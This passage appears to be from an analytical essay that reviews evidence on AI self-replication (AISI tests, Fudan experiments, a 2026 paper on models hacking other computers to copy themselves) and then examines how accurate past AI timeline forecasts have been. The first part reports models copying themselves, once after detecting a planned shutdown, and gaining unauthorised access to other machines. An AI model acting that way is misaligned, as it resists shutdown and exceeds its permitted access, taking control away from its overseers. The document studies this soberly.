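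AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks 11 of the 20 groups over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best on simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to get copies running and keep them running. AISI concluded that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected.

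Models can get much better at the individual steps of self-replication long before they are likely to complete all of them. If each of four steps works 20% of the time, independently of the others, all four work about once in 600 attempts. At 60% each, the chance is 13%, and at 90% it is 66%. Scores on individual steps therefore overstated how close models were to replicating in 2025, but the chance of completing the whole sequence can climb quickly once the steps become reliable.

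The tests measured whether models could do these things when asked. AISI reported no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously, so its results up to 2025 did not support Omohundro's central point. They don't count heavily against him either, since he was writing about much more capable systems.

### The Fudan experiments

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made a much stronger claim in December 2024, in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested two models whose weights anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, each with about 70 billion weights. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer, and told the model to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. Llama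 succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

The choice of downloadable models matters because only an agent that has its own weights can make an independent copy of itself. An agent built on one of OpenAI's models can copy the program that sends requests to the model, but not the model itself, which stays on servers that OpenAI controls. If OpenAI cuts off access, both the original and the copy stop working.

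In a later, larger experiment, reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues asked 32 models, again ten times each, to set up a copy of themselves in a separate virtual machine. Eleven succeeded at least once. The two best, one from the French company Mistral and a smaller Qwen model, each succeeded seven times. A Qwen model with only 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home computer, succeeded three times. Models that scored higher on a general test of ability tended to replicate more often, with a correlation of about 0.69.

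Seven successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The Qwen model that had succeeded nine times in 2024 succeeded no more than seven times in the new test, which could be due to chance or to the harder task.

The main objection is that the researchers supplied much of what the models needed. They told the models to replicate and gave them login details for the target machine, which was a virtual machine on the same physical server. The weights and startup scripts were in a folder the models could read. Nobody was trying to stop the models, and they didn't have to pay for anything. However, Pan and colleagues gave no step-by-step instructions and deliberately left some necessary software off the list of what to install, so the models had to work out what was missing. The successful models showed that they could install themselves on a computer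 they had permission to use. Few people would have expected this of a program in 2010, but it is much less than the title of the first paper claims.

Some of the more alarming results also depend on the set-up. In the 2024 test of avoiding shutdown, the researchers had added code that told the system to replicate before it stopped. In the 2025 experiments, however, they report that a system working on another task sometimes found signs that people planned to shut it down, and copied itself without being told to. This is their closest result to what Omohundro described. But the researchers designed the situation to see whether this would happen, so the result doesn't show how often a model would copy itself in ordinary use.

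### Results from 2026

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, released in May 2026, addresses part of the objection to the Fudan work. It reports tests in which models gained access to other computers themselves and then set up copies there. This is a significant step beyond installing a copy on a machine that the researchers had already made accessible.

The paper distinguishes the danger of people deliberately releasing self-replicating AI from the danger of AI replicating on its own initiative. It argues that even people with few resources may soon be able to release such AI, and that containing it will be much harder once it can run on cheap hardware. It also notes that leading models have tried to copy themselves in controlled tests, but usually in response to something specific in the situation. Omohundro's argument concerns only AI that replicates on its own initiative,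 since an AI that copies itself on command doesn't need a drive to do so.

Reviews of the evidence have been more cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that models could not yet combine the necessary abilities reliably over long periods in the real world. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) examined 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help AI escape human control. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability and applied outside the laboratory, and the majority rating was used. Two of the studies covered autonomous replication. They pointed in opposite directions, and the team rated the evidence "speculative". None of the 19 studies scored highly for applying outside the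 laboratory.

Uuk and colleagues say that their rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the event. They add that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions, since that would mean releasing a self-copying AI onto the internet. One would therefore expect weak evidence even if the ability existed.

### From one copy to a lasting population

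A test usually ends when the first copy works. Sustained replication requires each copy to make, on average, at least one more before somebody shuts it down or it loses its computer. Fermi's nuclear reactor had the same kind of threshold. If 100 copies and their descendants each make an average of 0.9 more, they produce 900 further copies before dying out. If the average is 1.1, the fiftieth generation has about 11,700 members. Success in a single trial is weak evidence of which side of the threshold a system would fall on, because the average also depends on how quickly people notice and respond.

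Each copy also needs computing power. If a suitable chip rents for $2 an hour, a copy that uses one must bring in about $1,460 a month to keep running legally. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) examines AI systems that could pay for their own computing, and describes them as a near-term possibility. It mentions people who already use agent software for trading and freelance work. Those agents have human owners who can cover their losses, but an independent agent that made the same mistakes would run out of money. An agent that used other people's computers illegally would avoid the rent, but the computers' owners would have a reason to remove it.

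None of this published evidence shows that an AI system has sustained a population of copies in the real world without human help. That lack of evidence is a weaker guide to the end of 2026 than it may seem, because AISI's figures stop in 2025, Uuk and colleagues considered only models available by the middle of that year, and models have since become much better at long technical tasks. Any first lasting case seems more likely to begin with a person releasing such a system on purpose than with a model escaping on its own. A case that began with a deliberate release would confirm that AI can replicate in the real world, but it would not settle whether Omohundro was right about why AI would do so.

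## What studies of past forecasts have found

A few researchers have collected large numbers of forecasts and looked for patterns in the errors. Until about 2016, they mainly warned that people expect human-level AI too early. Since 2025, they have more often found that forecasters underestimate how much AI will improve over the next year or two.

### Ninety-five predicted dates

The best-known collection of predictions is the one used in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Two researchers at the Singularity Institute had searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the date by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance of AI, if there was one, and the middle of the range if the forecaster gave a range. If a forecaster gave a date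 only for superintelligence or for some partial form of AI, he used that date unadjusted.

Predicted dates for human-level AI commonly differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala considered this strong evidence of poor forecasting, since two predictions fifty years apart can't both be nearly right. Research on expert judgement had led them to expect poor forecasts. Experts do well at repeated tasks where they soon learn whether they were right, but human-level AI will arrive only once, and most people who predict it get no feedback for decades.

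They also distinguished progress that mostly takes effort from progress that needs a new idea. People can estimate the first kind fairly well, as when a company announces the release date of a video game. Their example of the second kind was the Riemann hypothesis, and they noted that mathematicians seldom predict when someone will solve such problems. Events in 2026 support their point. AI apparently solved one Millennium Prize Problem in September and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, decades before the median AI researcher had expected any such result.

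Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the old joke that human-level AI is always about twenty years away, soon enough to sound important but late enough that the forecaster will have retired. Of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). Kurzweil's date, 24 years away when he published *The Singularity Is Near*, and Legg's, 17 years away in 2011, both fall in this range. But the clustering doesn't prove bias, because someone who thinks human-level AI is 60 years away has less reason to publish a forecast. A better sign of bias is a forecaster who keeps postponing the date. I. J. Good moved his from 1978 to 1994, whereas Legg has not changed his.

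Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and their time spans were similar to those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala suspected that the newer predictions suffered from the same errors. This comparison is weaker than it looks because only forecasts with short enough time spans could have failed by 2012. For a forecast made in 1970, that meant a predicted date less than 42 years away.

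Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes–Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed in 2007. It holds that people expect AI towards the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years of the expected death. About 17% would have fallen that close if the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years on either side of the expected death, so there is little support for the law. Kurzweil's predicted date fits it well, since he will be 81 in 2029, but Legg will only be in his mid-fifties in 2028. The test does not address the looser claim that most forecasters expect to live to see human-level AI.

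### An error in the spreadsheet

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) claimed that experts' predictions could not be told apart from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this claim came from a misread spreadsheet. The published data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction. One of its entries, "expert authority", seems to have meant either that an expert gave an opinion without further reasons or that a non-expert relied on experts' opinions. There were 62 such entries, the same as the number of supposed experts in the paper. Kurzweil, Good, Rodney Brooks, Hans Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

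Sotala (2016) accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the mistake because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who made them.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
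| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Still, the groups do seem to differ as one would expect, since people who choose to build general intelligence are likely to think it possible soon. The table doesn't show which group judges best. Grace did not have time to repeat the original comparison with a proper list of experts, so these data don't show whether expertise helps. By then the faulty claim had spread, and Armstrong and colleagues had repeated it in their 2014 study of famous predictions.

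AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimated that forecasts are biased towards early dates by "roughly decades". It expected most of this bias to come from the selection problem already seen in the polls, which could make a group's median date around two decades too early. People who predict early dates are also more likely to announce them, which might add less than another decade. These figures were guesses, and AI Impacts thought a large set of forecasts could still be fairly informative.

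The general-intelligence researchers in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI. Adding two decades to correct for their enthusiasm, as the first guess suggested, gives 2060, close to the 2061 found by a much broader survey in 2016. By December 2024, that broader group's date had moved to 2042. Either the enthusiasts were less biased than AI Impacts thought, or the broader group has since come to share their optimism, and this can't be settled until human-level AI arrives.

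### Old hype, and the methods of futurists

Muehlhauser found that AI forecasters have been too optimistic less often than people suggest when they argue, as they often do, that past failures are a reason not to believe current forecasts. The early years of AI did produce very optimistic predictions of human-level machines, but the boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow job. One such program configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. For the years between 1971 and 1992, the predictions Muehlhauser examined include only three published dates for human-level AI.

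Some famous failed forecasts are also less clear than they seem. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Minsky denied having said so, and the article made at least one careless error, calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Herbert Simon, another pioneer, did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon also expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. That makes Simon's economic forecast more reasonable, but his technical forecast was still badly wrong.

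In the early years of AI, it would have been hard to tell which forecasters to trust. Armstrong and colleagues compared the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report criticizing the field. They concluded that, by every reasonable measure, the field's founders should have been more reliable than a philosopher from outside it, yet Dreyfus turned out to be right. Muehlhauser read the report himself and agreed that it was largely correct about the AI methods of its day, and for roughly the right reasons.

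In 2022 the programmer Dan Luu compared futurists by how they reasoned. He started with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose results he already knew. All of them had poor records. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Kurzweil scored 7% on a Wikipedia list of his predictions, which an admirer had cited alongside the claim of 86%. Armstrong's assessors gave him 24% and 42% for other sets of predictions, which shows how much these scores depend on which predictions are included and who grades them.

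Luu thought these futurists failed because they applied one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and did not learn from their mistakes. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year and would be adding more than a year within a decade. By Luu's figures, the actual annual gain was 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, numbers Kurzweil had rounded up to fit his theory.

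Luu's evidence about good forecasters is weaker. His independent list contained none, so he added some from memory, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the economist Bryan Caplan, who scored 100%. Luu admits that this may have introduced bias, since people tend to remember predictions that came true. Caplan earned his perfect score mostly by betting against other people's extravagant claims, while Yegge was trying to predict what would change, so Yegge may be the better forecaster despite his lower score.

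### Forecasters who expected too little

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs the expert panel whose AGI dates appeared among the polls, held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Three concerned scores on the AI benchmarks MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). A fourth was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

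| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The ratios in the four rows multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That would be overwhelming evidence if the four outcomes were independent, but they all happened largely because language models improved faster than expected, so the four questions together provide little more evidence than one. The experts did badly too, since on average they thought these outcomes only about 25% likely.

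The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on this question, but over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate.

The institute's newer panel made a similar mistake about AI. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the hard problems on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the test had only 15 problems,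 of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had already solved three between them. Five successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 62%, so although the forecast for 2030 was clearly too low, the test was too small to measure by how much.

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it by less. The leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, and things they said would take six months generally took six to 18 months. Todd also included his own misses. He had expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, but it reached 94% in September 2026. He had also given AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027.

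Even the very aggressive *AI 2027* scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Todd attributes his own errors to a change in the trend. AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 he was not sure this would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old pace and the new one.

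Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 were close on some measures, too low on others, and too high on at least one, so the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was on a cybersecurity benchmark, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says that forecasters were about right on benchmarks in 2025, underestimated revenue, and overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

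AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression from Todd's because it tracks what it calls the loudest predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 was correct, which was that AI would reach the Olympiad gold standard by 2025. The failures included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. Five forecasts are too few for a reliable percentage, but they fit a plausible pattern in which forecasters have tended to underestimate how soon AI would do well on tests, while the most famous ones have overestimated how soon it would affect jobs.

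### What the misses imply for superintelligence

A forecaster might date AGI by estimating how much progress remains and dividing by the speed of progress. If progress turns out to be twice as fast as estimated, the wait should halve. In the spring of 2026, the institute's median expert gave 2050 as the year of AGI. Halving those 24 years would bring the date forward to 2038.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey in which the median expert expected METR's time horizon, at 80% success, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open. Yet the survey's panel gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

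These answers could be consistent, because the institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, while the time horizon covers tidy technical tasks. Chess showed that skill at one task can be a poor guide to general ability. Some early AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. It took 40, and the winning program, Deep Blue, could only play chess. Today's benchmarks cover far more than chess, so if models beat forecasts on them, that is a good reason to expect human-level AI somewhat sooner. How much sooner depends on whether the abilities still missing, such as judgement, are improving at a similar pace.

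Dates for superintelligence should be revised with less confidence, because they also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which forecasts of test scores don't measure. The forecasters with the best recent records disagree about the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. This evidence is indirect, since those beliefs were about risks, not dates, and many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI. A more relevant question, which will be settled in 2030, is whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

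### Extending a measured trend

Forecasters who study past errors usually recommend starting from a measured trend rather than an expert's impression. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than one person's answer, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly or rarely happen.

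The most elaborate attempt to date AI by extending trends was the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system, using biological comparisons. A human brain does about 10^24 calculations between birth and adulthood, by her estimate, and all the nervous systems in evolutionary history did about 10^41. She gave different weights to these and several intermediate figures. In simplified form, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year t when

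S(t) × F × 2^(t/p) ≥ N × 2^(−t/a)

The left side is the computing a developer can buy, where S is the amount spent on one training run, F is the number of calculations a dollar bought at the start, and p is how many years that number takes to double. The right side is the computing required, where N is the requirement at the start and a is how many years better algorithms take to halve it. Cotra's 50% date was about 2050.

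In a 2026 review, the blogger Scott Alexander judged that Cotra's model had been right about much, including the central importance of computing power, but that one parameter had made its result wrong. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the required computing every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated that the halving time for language models was about eight months. From 2020 to 2026, halving every two and a half years would cut the requirement about fivefold, while halving every eight months would cut it about 500-fold. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, falling hardware prices would take about 16 years to make up the difference.

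This is the main objection to relying on trends. A model that multiplies several trends together can be right about most of them and still be wrong by decades, and the final date doesn't show which number is wrong. Cotra's date of 2050, like the other forecasts, is still open, so the case against it is incomplete. Transformative AI has not arrived, and Alexander could compare the date only with what forecasters now expect.

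To judge whether a trend will last, Armstrong and Sotala suggest imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. They thought Moore's law would survive most changes that left a market economy and avoided a major catastrophe. Robin Hanson's sequence of economic eras looked more fragile, since Armstrong and colleagues could imagine the industrial revolution starting much later if Europe had lacked large coal reserves. The exercise helps find hidden assumptions, but it would not have caught Cotra's mistake, which was a wrong number rather than a fragile pattern.

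### Probabilities and definitions

Armstrong and Sotala's main advice was to be much less certain about any date for AI, which in practice means giving probabilities for a range of dates instead of a single year. But a range can be too wide to guide decisions. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs that might take "five to 500 years", which may have been honest but was too wide to be useful.

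Stating probabilities doesn't prevent overconfidence, but it lets other people measure it. The superforecasters gave careful probabilities in 2022, yet they gave the Olympiad result only a 2.3% chance. Todd reports that three of the five formal forecasts he scored fell within his stated range, and that both misses were for much slower progress than occurred. Five results are too few to show whether his ranges were too narrow, but fifty would be enough, and they would reveal much more than a list of single-year predictions.

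A range of forecast dates is only useful if everyone knows what event the dates refer to. Alexander Kruel asked AI researchers when machines would be roughly as good as humans, and AI Impacts found that they understood the question very differently. Pei Wang thought it meant a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, even if it behaves differently. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when machines would do around 80% of human jobs at least as well as people. If both men had given only a year, Kruel would have compared dates for different events without knowing it.

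The Forecasting Research Institute now settles such points beforehand. In its 2026 survey, a system counted as AGI only if it outperformed the strong professionals it was compared with on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks and cost no more than five times as much as they did. More than half of the panel then had to agree that such a system existed.

A precisely worded question can still be a bad one. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute had made people choose between slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, without a "none of these" option. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its report after the blogger titotal helped explain another error, which came from asking people to predict how the panel would later judge progress. Suppose Fay gives rapid progress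 a 30% chance and thinks everyone will agree afterwards about whether it happened. If asked what share of the panel will report rapid progress, her best single guess is zero, not 30%.

People who fix a definition early may also choose the wrong one. A committee defining machine intelligence in 1957 might well have chosen winning the world chess championship as the test.

### Remembering the right people

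Kurzweil and Legg now look like good forecasters partly because their dates are close and still possible. If a hundred people in 2010 had each picked a year at random from 2011 to 2060, about ten would have chosen a year from 2027 to 2031. Anyone searching in 2026 for people who foresaw human-level AI would find those ten, and could probably find a convincing argument in something each had written. The same small group of confident forecasters also produced Goertzel's date of 2016, Markram's of 2019 and Hall's of 2021, which few people now cite as evidence of foresight.

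Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts still deserve some weight despite this. Kurzweil was already one of the most famous futurists alive in 2005, so nobody had to search for him afterwards. Legg published his reasoning in 2009, so readers can judge it separately from the date he predicted. A fair comparison would start with a list of forecasters drawn up before anyone knew how they had done, as Luu tried to do with Wikipedia's futurists. It would also give more credit for specific predictions that few other people made. Some people were bound to name a year in the late 2020s, and many did, but very few predicted in 2009 that training layered networks to generate sequences would take researchers much of the way to machine intelligence.
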